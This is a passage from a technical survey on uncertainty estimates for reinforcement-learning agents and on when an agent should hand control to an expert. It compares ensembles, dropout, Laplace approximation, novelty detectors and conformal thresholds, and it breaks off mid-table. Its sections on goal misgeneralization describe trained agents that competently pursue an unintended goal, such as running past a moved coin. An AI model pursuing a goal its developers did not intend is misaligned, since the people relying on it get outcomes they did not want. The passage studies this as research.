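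Their method, LEEP, trains four PPO policies on different but overlapping samples of the levels. Training penalizes each policy for departing from a combined policy, which takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns to each action and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. On new levels, LEEP clearly beat PPO with an entropy bonus in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. It also avoided the decline in Maze.

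Where its members disagree, the combined policy spreads probability across the actions they favor. Suppose two versions of the office robot's policy have trained in different buildings. At a new junction, one gives left a probability of 0.97 and the other gives right 0.97, with 0.01 for each remaining action. Each policy has an entropy of 0.17 nats, the same as at a familiar junction. Combined by the LEEP rule, they give left and right about 0.49 each, and the entropy is 0.75 nats. The increase comes entirely from the disagreement between the two policies, so a monitor that measured only one policy's entropy would not detect that the junction was unfamiliar.

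## Other estimates of uncertainty and what each can detect

A monitor with access to both office-robot policies could use their disagreement at the new junction as a sign of uncertainty. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged policy is exactly the sum of the average entropy of its members and their disagreement.

### Splitting entropy into indecision and disagreement

Suppose an ensemble has k policies π₁, …, π_k, and π̄ is their average. In any state,

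H(π̄) = (1/k) Σ H(πᵢ) + (1/k) Σ KL(πᵢ ‖ π̄),

where KL(πᵢ ‖ π̄) = Σ πᵢ(a) log(πᵢ(a)/π̄(a)) measures how far member i's probabilities are from the average. The formula follows from writing −Σ πᵢ(a) log π̄(a) as H(πᵢ) + KL(πᵢ ‖ π̄) and averaging over the members. Because the πᵢ average to π̄, the left side becomes H(π̄).

The second term is also called the mutual information between the action and the member. It measures how much an observer who sees the action learns about which member chose it. It is zero if all members assign the same action probabilities.

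Two ensembles with two actions can have the same total entropy for opposite reasons:

| Members' probabilities | Total entropy (nats) | Members' mean entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

In the first ensemble, both members assign similar probabilities to the actions, perhaps because the actions are equally good. In the second, each member puts most of its probability on one action, but training did not determine which one.

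*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) supports using the disagreement term to detect novelty. Its experiments compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty on a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images most reliably. A measure based only on each member's top choice gave a weaker signal, because it is zero whenever the top choices agree. But the measure that matched the task's loss was best for deciding which cases a model should answer.

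Disagreement between policies can still have a harmless cause. If two PPO agents train on a two-armed bandit where both arms always give a reward of 1, they may commit by chance to different arms. Their disagreement is then high, although neither agent could get more reward by learning more. Their value estimates would agree, since both would learn that each arm gives a reward of 1.

### Ensembles of value estimates

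In a value ensemble, each member predicts the return, and the spread of the predictions is the uncertainty estimate. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), for example, uses the variance of action-value predictions across N independently initialised networks.

This measure can distinguish the two earlier junctions, which had the same policy entropy. At the junction where both turns reach the dock in three steps, both members value the left turn at 6.2, so the standard deviation is zero. At the junction where the robot hasn't learned which turn gives the shorter route, one member might value the left turn at 6.2 and the other at 3.1, for a standard deviation of 1.55.

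The variance does not include any error that the members share. If the true value is Q and the members' mean is μ, their average squared error is

(1/N) Σ (Qᵢ − Q)² = variance + (μ − Q)².

After the cleaner moves the dock, every member might still assign left a value of 6.2. The variance would then be zero, no matter how large the second term has become.

Ensembles also take a lot of compute to train. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that a five-member ensemble takes five training runs, while methods that need less compute draw all their variants from a single run. In its tests on medical and other images, ensembles detected unfamiliar inputs best. The paper suggests that variants from one run are too alike to capture as much epistemic uncertainty as an ensemble does.

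### Dropout and Masksembles in PPO

Monte Carlo dropout is one of the methods that need less computation. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout continues this after training, passes the same state through the network several times and measures how much the outputs vary. It needs only one network, but the agent may act worse with some units switched off.

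Masksembles uses a small, fixed set of masks, each of which defines a sub-network by switching off particular units. The sub-networks behave almost alike when the masks overlap a lot, and more like the members of an ensemble when they overlap little.

In *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) compared these methods on four Atari games and four simulated robots. Each method made four predictions per state. They measured policy disagreement in the games by taking the standard deviation of each action's logit across the four predictions, then averaging over the actions. They measured value disagreement as the standard deviation of the four predicted returns. For unfamiliar states, they used recordings of people playing advanced levels that the agents had never reached.

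| AUROC for unfamiliar states | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | Berzerk | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the averaged policy | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Masksembles, policy disagreement | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Masksembles, value disagreement | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Dropout, policy disagreement | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Dropout, value disagreement | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
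| Ensemble, policy disagreement | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Ensemble, value disagreement | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Entropy was no better than chance in any game, even in the results the paper labels as its best for entropy. These results are worse than the median of 0.63 for the trained CoinRun policies. Bykovets and colleagues had expected entropy to be unreliable, because two actions can be equally good and because the entropy bonus affects the result.

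Entropy may have done worse than disagreement partly because action probabilities omit some of the information in the logits. Two sub-networks with logits of (1, 0) and (11, 10) have identical action probabilities, so the mutual information is zero even though their corresponding logits differ by 10. The comparison therefore does not show how well the disagreement term in the entropy formula would have done alone.

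Entropy could not have detected unfamiliar states on the simulated robots, because their policies used the same σ in every state. These unfamiliar states came from altering gravity, friction or the dimensions of the robot's body. Policy disagreement had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85 with Masksembles and 0.37 to 0.68 with dropout.

The better detectors usually reduce the agent's reward somewhat. In the robot task HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO scored 3,057, Masksembles 2,674 and dropout 2,015. The ensembles mostly failed to learn, scoring 123 in Seaquest, where ordinary PPO scored 3,899. PPO is designed to learn from data collected by roughly the current policy, but the four ensemble members pooled their experience, so three quarters of each member's data came from other policies.

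Training the members separately caused a different problem. In the robot task Swimmer, the members learned incompatible ways of moving, so the combined policy scored 0.4, while a randomly chosen member averaged 171. LEEP's penalty, described in the previous section, guards against this. The weak ensemble results are therefore evidence about how to train ensembles with PPO, not about how informative disagreement is among agents that have learned the task.

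In Walker2d, the ensemble's policy disagreement had a misleadingly high AUROC of 0.98, while the ensemble scored only 129, compared with 2,959 for ordinary PPO. Bykovets and colleagues explain that the ensemble's policy had collapsed and visited very similar states in normal use, which made the altered environments easy to tell apart.

Value disagreement can also be high in ordinary situations. The simulated ant starts each episode in mid-air, where no action makes much difference and an expert could do little to help. Bykovets and colleagues found substantial value uncertainty there.

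Dropout and ensembles may not improve error detection enough to justify the extra computation. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) compared several scores on predictions from EGO4D, a collection of first-person videos, using a model with 63.5% accuracy. The AUROC was 0.67 for plain softmax entropy, 0.65 for entropy with dropout and 0.67 for the entropy of a three-member ensemble. At matched thresholds, the other scores led to the same decision as plain entropy about whether to act or defer at least 98% of the time. The model was not a PPO policy, so the result mainly shows that a method that is better at detecting novelty need not be better at detecting errors.

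### Why an ensemble can agree on an error

Ensemble members usually have the same kind of training data and network, so they can make the same mistake. If every training building had its staircase behind a grey door, all the members may treat a red door as safe. Adding members would make their average less noisy but would not correct the shared assumption.

Ensemble members can also agree where they have no data. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) fitted a ten-member ensemble to separate clusters of points from a curve. Between the clusters, the members' predictions were close together, although the data did not determine the curve there. Networks that interpolate in the same smooth way will make the same predictions.

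One remedy is to give each member its own fixed random function g, called a prior, and add it to a trainable function f, so that the member predicts f + g. Training makes f cancel g's effect where there are data, but part of g can remain elsewhere and keep the members' predictions different. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that the usual prior, a random ReLU network, did not prevent the collapse. It was almost a straight line over the whole range, so a member that had learned to cancel it at the clusters of data could also cancel it between them. With a prior made of random waves, the members' predictions stayed different, and their uncertainty grew with distance from the data.

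Such priors need another change when used for values. Value estimates are usually trained on the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the random function enters the training target and acts like noise in the reward. Diaz-Bone and colleagues separated the random function's signal from the reward signal and tested their method on a simulated cart that swings up a pole. It distinguished rarely visited states from common ones better than ordinary training did, and its uncertainty followed the actual value error more closely.

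### Random network distillation

Random network distillation also uses a fixed random function, but needs no ensemble. A second network learns to predict that function's output in the states the agent visits. Its predictions should be accurate in familiar states, so a large error suggests that it has trained on few similar states.

In *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Selby and Staley (2022) trained a distiller alongside a PPO agent on a version of Breakout with a black background, then made the background grey in steps. The standard method did not separate the shades well enough, apparently because the distiller extrapolated too accurately.

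For example, suppose the random function is p(x) = x and training covers x between 0 and 0.1. A distiller that learns a straight line also predicts p correctly at x = 1, so it has no error on this unfamiliar input. Selby and Staley replaced p with sin(βp), and β = 3 worked best. Between 0 and 0.1, sin(3x) is almost a straight line with a slope of 3. At x = 1, that line predicts 3 but the true value is 0.14, so the error is large.

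They chose β using the same background changes they used in the test, and they did not test changes in the game's rules or physics. Their distiller also received the features that the PPO network had extracted from the image. This focuses the distiller on what matters to the policy, but prevents it from detecting anything those features leave out. The method requires two small extra networks and, like value disagreement, measures familiarity, not how good the action is.

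### The last-layer Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation estimates how precisely the data determine the weights of a single trained network. It approximates the posterior over the weights as a Gaussian centred on their trained values. The covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, so the flatter the loss is in a given direction, the more uncertain the weights are in that direction.

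This gives the same standard errors as before for the biased coin from the first section. The full Hessian is impractical for a large network, so users often apply the method only to the last layer. They sample several sets of last-layer weights and compare the resulting policies.

Bui, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, use this method to help robots explore after learning from stored data. Each sampled policy m proposes a Gaussian with mean μₘ and variance σₘ², and the variance of the combined policy is the average of

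(μ − μₘ)² + σₘ²,

where μ is the mean of the μₘ. This is the continuous counterpart of the entropy split. The first term measures disagreement and the second measures the policies' own randomness.

On a simulated hopping robot, removing the sampled policies lowered the return from 88.2 to 83.4. When the friction changed between the stored data and later use, removing them lowered the return more, from 48.0 to 30.8. Sampling added only about 3% to the time needed to choose actions. These results support using the method to guide exploration, which does not require it to raise an alarm at the right moment.

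The meaning of the variance also depends on the training loss. Bui and colleagues weight the log-probability of each action by its estimated value. With their flat prior over weights, multiplying all rewards by ten would make the loss ten times as steep and cut the estimated variance of the weights to a tenth, even though the data would contain no new information.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compared the last-layer Laplace method with a two-member ensemble on SmolVLA, a robot policy with 550 million weights. Disagreement between the two separately trained ensemble members tracked the robot's success rate much more closely than disagreement between a model and a second one sampled by the Laplace method. The Laplace fit took about five hours per checkpoint on one graphics card, longer than training the ensemble.

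A likely reason, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), is that the last-layer method treats the features from earlier layers as certain. If those layers discard the colour of the floor, no choice of last-layer weights can respond to a red floor. The Gaussian also has only one peak, so it cannot represent two quite different policies that fit the data equally well.

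### Variance of returns

The variance of the return measures how widely the outcome could vary if the agent carries on by itself. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, estimate it with one addition to ordinary value learning. Besides the expected return Q, the agent learns the expected squared return M. For a reward r and next-step estimates Q′ and M′, the target for M is

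r² + 2γrQ′ + γ²M′,

and the variance is M − Q².

Suppose the robot is one step away from a corridor that leads to a return of 6.2 or 3.1 with equal probability. Then Q′ = 4.65 and M′ = 24.03. With r = −1 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives M = 12.09 and Q = 3.19, so the variance is about 1.9. The formulas printed in the paper omit r from the middle term, which would make the variance 18.7. The omission may be only a misprint, since the learned variances in the experiments broadly resembled those that Singi and colleagues measured by running the policy repeatedly.

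The tests used three small grid worlds. In two of them, the agent's chosen move worked with probability 0.45, and otherwise the agent moved in a random direction. In the third, the agent saw only the five-by-five patch around it, so different places could look identical. In two of the three worlds, four of the five states with the highest estimated variance were also among the five with the highest true variance, but in the remaining world only one was.

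Asking an expert for help in high-variance states improved returns. The comparison agent learned when to ask by receiving a penalty for each call during training, which took about 70,000 calls in the slippery worlds. The variance method needed no calls during training. It did about as well as the comparison agent in one slippery world, worse in the other, and better in the third world when allowed between two and eight calls.

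This method mostly detects aleatoric uncertainty. In the slippery worlds, the expert's moves never slipped, so calling the expert helped even when the agent had already chosen the best action. On the office robot's polished floor, an expert who slipped as often as the robot might add nothing.

Variance can also be low when there is a problem. If the robot always fails from some state, its return there has no variance, even though an expert might have succeeded. The estimate is also based on returns seen in training, so it does not change when someone moves the dock.

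### Errors in predicting what happens next

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. A monitor can compare this prediction with the actual next state, but only after the agent has acted. The comparison can reveal changes in the environment that don't affect the current observation, and the entropy of a memoryless policy can't detect these changes.

An ensemble of dynamics models provides two scores, the disagreement among the models and their prediction error. Disagreement depends only on the state and the action, so when a robot with a newly broken wheel reaches a familiar junction, the models make the same predictions as before and disagree no more than usual. Their prediction error can still rise, because the robot no longer moves as they predict.

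Randomness in the environment also causes prediction errors. One way to allow for it is to draw several possible next states from each model and keep only the smallest error. If the robot slipped on one step in five during training, a good model's samples will include slips, so a single slip will not raise the score. For the same reason, the score may not rise if the floor changes and the robot now slips on four steps in five. Detecting that change requires counting outcomes over many steps.

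*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how well two learned models support an observed transition and its reversal. The paper states that this comparison is not an uncertainty method. A detector can detect a change in the environment without measuring what the agent doesn't know.

### Density and distance

Density and distance scores measure how unusual an observation is, usually without involving the policy. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input x is from the mean μ of the familiar data, using their covariance Σ to set the scale:

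(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

If a robot's speed averages 1 metre per second with a standard deviation of 0.1, a speed of 1.3 scores 9. If speed and motor power normally rise together, that speed at low power scores higher.

The formula works best when the familiar data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. Kernel density estimation handles other shapes by placing a small bump on each familiar example and summing them, but it becomes unreliable when inputs have many dimensions. An autoencoder, like the one in the CoinRun test, can miss strange inputs because it sometimes reconstructs them well. Deep SVDD, which researchers have also used to trigger calls for help, measures an input's distance from the centre of the familiar data in a learned set of features.

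These scores take little computation for a handful of sensor readings, but they need a collection of familiar data. They will not rise when a robot makes a wrong turn in a familiar corridor, but they may rise when it sees harmless orange paint.

### Eight detectors on one lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly. A deep Q-learning agent controlled a simulated lunar lander with eight state variables and four actions. The detectors learned from 30 normal runs, and the researchers then tested them on 20 runs for each anomaly. Each test run lasted 500 steps, with the anomaly starting at step 166.

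Some of the faults corrupted the recorded observations after the run, for example by adding noise or substituting older readings. Others changed the live simulation, for example by jamming an engine command or exaggerating the lander's movements.

| Detector | Main signal | Mean AUROC | Mean steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics ensemble | Smallest sampled prediction error | 0.874 | 272 |
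| Time-series features | Statistics over a moving window | 0.839 | 49 |
| Kernel density | Rarity of the state | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of predictions | 0.720 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.705 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the mean | 0.649 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast similar trajectories separate | 0.539 | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | Deviations added up over time | 0.495 | 146 |

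The benchmark did not include policy entropy among its detectors, so we cannot tell from it how policy entropy would rank. For a Q-learning agent, policy entropy would be zero in every state, and converting the agent's values into a softmax policy would require choosing a temperature.

The best detector depended on the fault. Time-series features almost perfectly detected noise, missing readings and readings shuffled over time, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. The dynamics ensemble was best for exaggerated movements (0.927) and for a gradual drift in the dynamics (0.869). When movements changed only while the lander fired its main engine, the best detector reached 0.636. Delayed readings were also hard to detect, at 0.697, because each was an ordinary state that arrived late.

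For the jammed engine, kernel density did best, at 0.919. Mittag and colleagues caution that it responded to the unusual states the lander then drifted into rather than identifying the broken engine. A density score can therefore reveal a change in dynamics, as long as the change leads to unusual states.

The data come from one trained agent in one simple environment, so the ranking may differ for agents that take images as input. The labels record only whether the researchers had introduced a fault, not whether the agent's actions had become wrong.

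### Good ranking and late alarms

The dynamics ensemble had the best AUROC but was the slowest to raise an alarm. Raising an alarm requires a threshold, which AUROC does not use. Mittag and colleagues set the ensemble's threshold at the highest score on held-out normal data, and set most other detectors' thresholds at a high percentile of normal scores.

Suppose 99% of normal scores are below 3, the other 1% are 10, and every score after a fault is 5. The AUROC is 0.99, but an alarm that requires a score above 10 never goes off. Lowering the threshold to 4 would catch the fault at once and cause about five false alarms in a normal run of 500 steps. The benchmark's average delays therefore partly reflect different rules for setting thresholds. They also count a missed fault as a delay of 334 steps. The dynamics ensemble had this delay when movements changed only with the main engine.

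A lower threshold would catch more faulty steps but also flag many normal ones. For exaggerated movements, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps would also flag 17% of normal steps, or about 57 in a 334-step period. Averaged over all nine faults, the false-alarm rate would be 38%. For exaggerated movements, time-series features ranked steps almost as well as the dynamics ensemble (0.899) and raised the alarm after 27 steps instead of 297.

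Time within an episode can also distort the ranking. A lander is in the air early and often on the ground later, so many scores change during a normal run. If a test compares scores after step 166 with scores before it, a detector that only counts steps gets a perfect AUROC.

Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each faulty score with one from the same step of a normal run. This lowered the AUROC for Lyapunov divergence from 0.901 to 0.539, and that for the dynamics ensemble from 0.935 to 0.874. Lyapunov divergence also had an AUROC of 0.812 on normal runs that were treated as if a fault had begun at step 166. The same check would be useful for policy entropy, because entropy can change as an episode moves from easy decisions to hard ones.

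### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration sets a threshold for any score, including policy entropy, with a known limit on the false-alarm rate. The user records n scores from normal use that were not used to train the detector, then sorts them from smallest to largest. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, the user sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 scores and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest.

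The proof assumes only that the new score and the n recorded scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, apart from ties, and it exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five.

Successive steps of an episode generally break this assumption, because neighbouring states are similar and scores drift with time. It is safer to treat each episode as one example and record its highest score. If the threshold is set at the highest score across 19 normal episodes, the chance of any false alarm in the next normal episode is at most 1 in 20. This still assumes that the next episode comes from the same conditions and that the policy has not changed.

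The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed faults, so a detector that assigned random scores would satisfy it without being able to detect faults. The limit also applies to the average over all episodes, not to each situation separately. A 5% overall rate could come from a 50% rate in a tenth of the episodes, such as those in the darkest corridors, and no false alarms in the rest.

Conformal methods can also provide ranges for predictions. *CLAPS* (2025) scales these ranges with a last-layer Laplace approximation, so they are wider where the model's estimated uncertainty is higher. For a robot's predicted return, calibration might show that 90% of errors are at most twice the estimated scale. The range would then be ±1 where the scale is 0.5 and ±3 where it is 1.5. The overall 90% guarantee still holds if the scale is poorly estimated, but the ranges will be wide in the wrong places.

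### Matching the estimate to the question

In the table below, "tested" means a work discussed so far measured the link, and "expected" means the link follows from how the estimate works but still needs testing.

| Estimate | Random environment | Lack of knowledge | Best action unknown | Unfamiliar situation | Action likely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | No | No | Proved for Thompson sampling | Tested, mixed | Tested on classifiers |
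| Policy disagreement | No | Expected | Expected, except for ties | Tested, mixed | Tested on a classifier, similar to entropy |
| Value disagreement | No | Tested on one task | Expected for action values | Tested, mixed | Untested |
| Random network distillation | No | Expected | No | Tested on background colour | Untested |
| Variance of returns | Tested in small grids | No | No | No | Untested |
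| Last-layer Laplace | No | Expected, for the last layer | Expected | Tested on images | Tested, weaker than a small ensemble |
| Dynamics-model error | Partly | Partly | No | Tested, good ranking but late alarms | Untested |
| Density or distance | No | Expected where data are sparse | No | Tested, depends on the fault | Untested |

The last column has the least evidence from reinforcement learning, although it often covers what a user most wants to know. The robot with the moved dock shows why the column is hard to fill. Nothing would make any of these estimates rise before the robot turns. When it reaches the end of the corridor and sees a bare wall, a dynamics model that predicted the dock will register an error. That error can prompt a call for help with the return trip, but it comes too late to prevent the wrong turn.

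## Handing control to an expert when entropy is high

An agent that can hand over control has to decide at each step whether to act or to ask for help. The simplest rule based on policy entropy is to ask whenever the entropy exceeds a threshold. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this rule in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their PPO agent did better with the rule than without any help, but significantly worse than when it asked for help at random.

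### When a request is worth its cost

Let V_E(s) be the expected return if the expert acts in state s, Q(s,a) the expected return if the novice takes action a there, and c the cost of asking. The novice should ask when

Σ π(a|s)·(V_E(s) − Q(s,a)) > c.

The left side is the expected loss that the expert would avoid. Policy entropy depends on the probabilities π(a|s) but not on the losses they multiply.

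Suppose the office robot receives a penalty of 1 for asking the expert. At a junction with two equally good routes, its policy gives each route a probability of 0.5, so the entropy is 0.69 nats. The expert can't improve on either route, so the expected loss from acting without asking is zero and the robot should act. At a ledge, the policy gives driving forward a probability of 0.99 and stopping 0.01, so the entropy is 0.06 nats. Driving forward has a 30% chance of causing a fall, which carries a penalty of 10 and which the expert would avoid. The expected loss from acting is about 3, more than the penalty for asking, so the robot should ask.

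No entropy threshold gives the right decision at both the junction and the ledge. A threshold between 0.06 and 0.69 nats makes the robot ask for help at the junction and drive on at the ledge. A lower threshold makes it ask at both places, and a higher one makes it ask at neither.

An entropy threshold can be the right rule under stricter conditions. Suppose there are always two actions, one right and one that loses D, and the robot takes the action it considers more likely to be right. If its probability p for that action is calibrated, the expected loss is (1 − p)·D, and the robot should ask the expert when this exceeds c, the loss from asking. With c = 1 and D = 10, it should ask when p is below 0.9, or equivalently when entropy is above 0.33 nats. With D = 100, the entropy threshold falls to 0.06 nats. A single threshold therefore works if the stakes are the same everywhere and the probabilities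 are calibrated, but PPO training doesn't ensure either condition.

*Test-time Prompt Intervention*, a 2025 paper on steering a language model's reasoning, relies on a similar assumption to justify intervening at high entropy. It argues that when entropy is close to zero, the action the model strongly prefers is probably the best one, so an intervention has little to add. But at the ledge, the robot strongly prefers the wrong action, and an intervention would add most there.

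### Choosing a threshold

Users rarely know how bad a mistake would be in each state, so they often set the threshold from the policy's entropies. They run the trained agent in its training environment, record the entropy at every step and choose, for example, the value that 10% of steps exceed. If the agent has mastered its training tasks, it needs no help with them, so this threshold has a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

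That rate can change in a new environment even if the agent performs as well as before. The office robot, for example, has much higher entropy in doorways than in corridors, so a threshold between the two values makes it ask only in doorways. If it spends 10% of its time in doorways, it asks on 10% of steps. In a building where it spends 30% of its time there, it would ask on 30%, although it handles each doorway equally well. Conformal calibration would not prevent this, because its guarantee assumes that conditions stay the same.

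Another option is to compare entropy with its recent values. *Guided-RLVR* (2026), a method for guiding language models during training, can intervene only at the end of a sentence, and only if the entropy there exceeds the highest of the last three values recorded at sentence ends by a set margin. The margin depends on how much recent values vary and increases as training progresses. If the last three values were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 nats and the margin was 0.15, the threshold would be 0.75 nats.

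A moving threshold can adjust as a policy's entropy falls during training, but it can also adjust to entropy that stays high because of a lasting problem. If the robot started in an unfamiliar building and its entropy was about 0.9 nats everywhere, its threshold would soon rise above 0.9 and it would stop asking the expert for help. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 nats, it would keep asking throughout.

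### Competent agents with the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that still act capably in a new environment but earn little reward because they appear to pursue a different goal. It distinguishes this failure, called goal misgeneralization, from a loss of capability, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

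Their best-known example uses CoinRun, the platform game from the PEOC experiment. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent that ran right earned as much as one that looked for the coin. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, their PPO agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

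This is a hard case for an entropy trigger because the agent has learned a clear way to behave and still follows it. In another test, an agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Its training did not determine which it should prefer, so asking for help would have been reasonable, but it went for the gem 89% of the time.

Agents can rank goals consistently, even goals they were never trained on. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour, some with one goal and others with two goals in sequence. They then placed pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. For each agent, they fitted a score to every object so that the probability of choosing one object over another depended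 only on the difference between their scores. For about 90% of the pairs not used in the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often.

The agents' preferences were therefore mostly consistent. Consistency doesn't imply low entropy, since an agent that chooses one object 55% of the time can also produce such scores. But Brown and Young's result makes it less plausible that agents will reliably look confused when they face an unfamiliar choice of goals.

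### Asking for help when the coin has moved

Trinh and colleagues used the moved coin to test whether an agent would ask for help at the right time. They trained a novice with PPO on levels with the coin at the far right. The expert was a second PPO agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places. They ran the novice on moved-coin levels with 1,000 random seeds. Each request gave the expert control for a single step.

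Trinh and colleagues tested five scores based on the novice's outputs: its entropy, the probability and logit of its most likely action, and the probability and logit of the action it had sampled. They set the thresholds at percentiles of each score on the training levels. Because the cost of an expert's time varies so much between applications, they did not assign a cost to requests and instead compared methods by the average reward at each request rate (the share of steps on which the novice requested help).

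All five scores led to higher rewards than never asking, even when requests were rare, and did not differ significantly from one another. Asking with a fixed probability at every step did significantly better than all five.

The percentile thresholds kept the request rate close to its target, even in the moved-coin levels. For example, a threshold meant to produce requests on 20% of steps produced them on close to 20%. This helps in planning an expert's workload, but it also suggests that moving the coin hardly changed the scores overall. If it had raised the novice's entropy overall, the novice would have asked for help more often than in training.

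The novice mostly handed control to the expert at the wall on the far right, after it had missed the coin. It rarely did so when it reached the coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was the only thing that had changed. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may detect at the wall that there is no coin and the level isn't ending as expected.

A simpler explanation is that the novice had almost no experience of standing at the wall without a coin there, because in training it would have touched the coin and ended the level. Ties between actions may also have raised the entropy, since running into a wall has much the same effect as standing still. In either case, the requests came after the mistake.

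### Why random requests did better

Let q be 1 on steps where the novice asks and 0 on all others, and let B be the gain from having the expert act on that step. If the gains from different steps simply add up, the average gain per step is

E[qB] = E[q]·E[B] + Cov(q, B).

The covariance is zero for random requests. At the same request rate, a score does better than random requests only if it selects steps where help is worth more than average. On this simplified view, the CoinRun result means that entropy selected steps where help was worth less than average.

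Suppose a level takes 50 steps and the novice never gets the coin alone. On each of the five steps before the coin, taking the expert's action would raise the chance of getting it by 20 percentage points, and on the other steps help makes no difference. With five requests, a perfect trigger uses one on each of those five steps, and the novice always gets the coin. If the requests are made at random, an average of half a request falls on those steps, which raises the chance by 10 points. If the trigger uses all its requests at the wall, the chance stays at zero.

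Trinh and colleagues give a similar explanation. Random requests also come at the beginning and middle of a level, where the expert can still lead the agent to the coin before it makes a mistake.

Handing over for only one step may have made late requests even less useful. At the wall, the expert might step left, back toward the coin. If the novice's entropy is lower there, the novice takes over and runs right again. Testing longer handovers, as Trinh and colleagues recommend, could show how much this affected the result.

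### Deep SVDD and the missing coin

Trinh and colleagues next tried Deep SVDD, which measures how far an observation is from the centre of the familiar data. They hoped it would detect a coin in the middle of a level as soon as one appeared.

One version used the raw image and barely did better than the action-based scores, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. The other used the features in the novice network's penultimate layer and did clearly better than the action-based scores, but only about as well as asking for help at random. Its requests were spread throughout the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between them and the appearance of the coin. So its advantage over entropy probably came from asking earlier rather than from detecting what had changed.

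To measure how much room for improvement was left, they trained two more triggers with PPO directly on the moved-coin levels, with the expert available. A user facing an unknown shift could not train a trigger this way, but the results show what a good trigger can achieve. Both did far better than any other method and even beat the expert playing alone. The novice must therefore sometimes make better choices than the expert, so asking for help can lower performance even when it carries no penalty.

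One of these triggers, which received the raw image, called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which received the novice's features, called the expert on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This second trigger tended to call the expert near ledges, where it mattered whether and how far the agent jumped. Coins often lay on ledges in these levels, so this was a good strategy even for a trigger that could not detect them.

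Trinh and colleagues conclude that the novice's features do not represent the coin at all. If they are right, no score calculated from those features, including entropy, could detect that the coin had moved. But they base this conclusion on the behavior of one trained trigger, and a trigger can fail to use information in its input.

An earlier result also suggests that "at all" is too strong. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents missed the real coin less often than this predicts, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. The coin must therefore have influenced their behaviour somewhat, though the later study used different agents.

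### YRC-Bench

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 19 environments. They call the problem "learning to yield and request control" (YRC) and their benchmark YRC-Bench. It includes three MiniGrid tasks, in which the agent moves through a small grid; 11 Procgen video games; and five CLIPort tasks, in which a robot arm handles objects. The test versions have larger grids, harder game levels, or objects with new shapes and colours.

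Danesh and colleagues evaluated more than 2,600 coordination policies from 23 methods. A coordination policy decides whether the novice or the expert acts at each step. In the grids and games, both were PPO agents, and the experts had trained on the test versions. For the robot arm, the experts were hand-written programs and the novices had learned from 100 demonstrations.

Unlike the CoinRun study, the benchmark penalizes the agent for using the expert. Each step under the expert's control subtracts α·R̄ from the agent's reward, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α is between 0 and 1. If the expert earns 10 in an average episode of 50 steps, R̄ is 0.2. At α = 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 per step, or 2 for 20 steps. At α = 1, an agent that left the whole episode to the expert would earn about zero on average. The final score combines the returns at several values of α, so a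 method has to do well under different penalties.

The hard part is choosing a threshold without access to the expert or the test environment. Danesh and colleagues solve this by rehearsing the handover in the training environment, with agents that imitate the roles in the real test:

| Role | Real test | Rehearsal |
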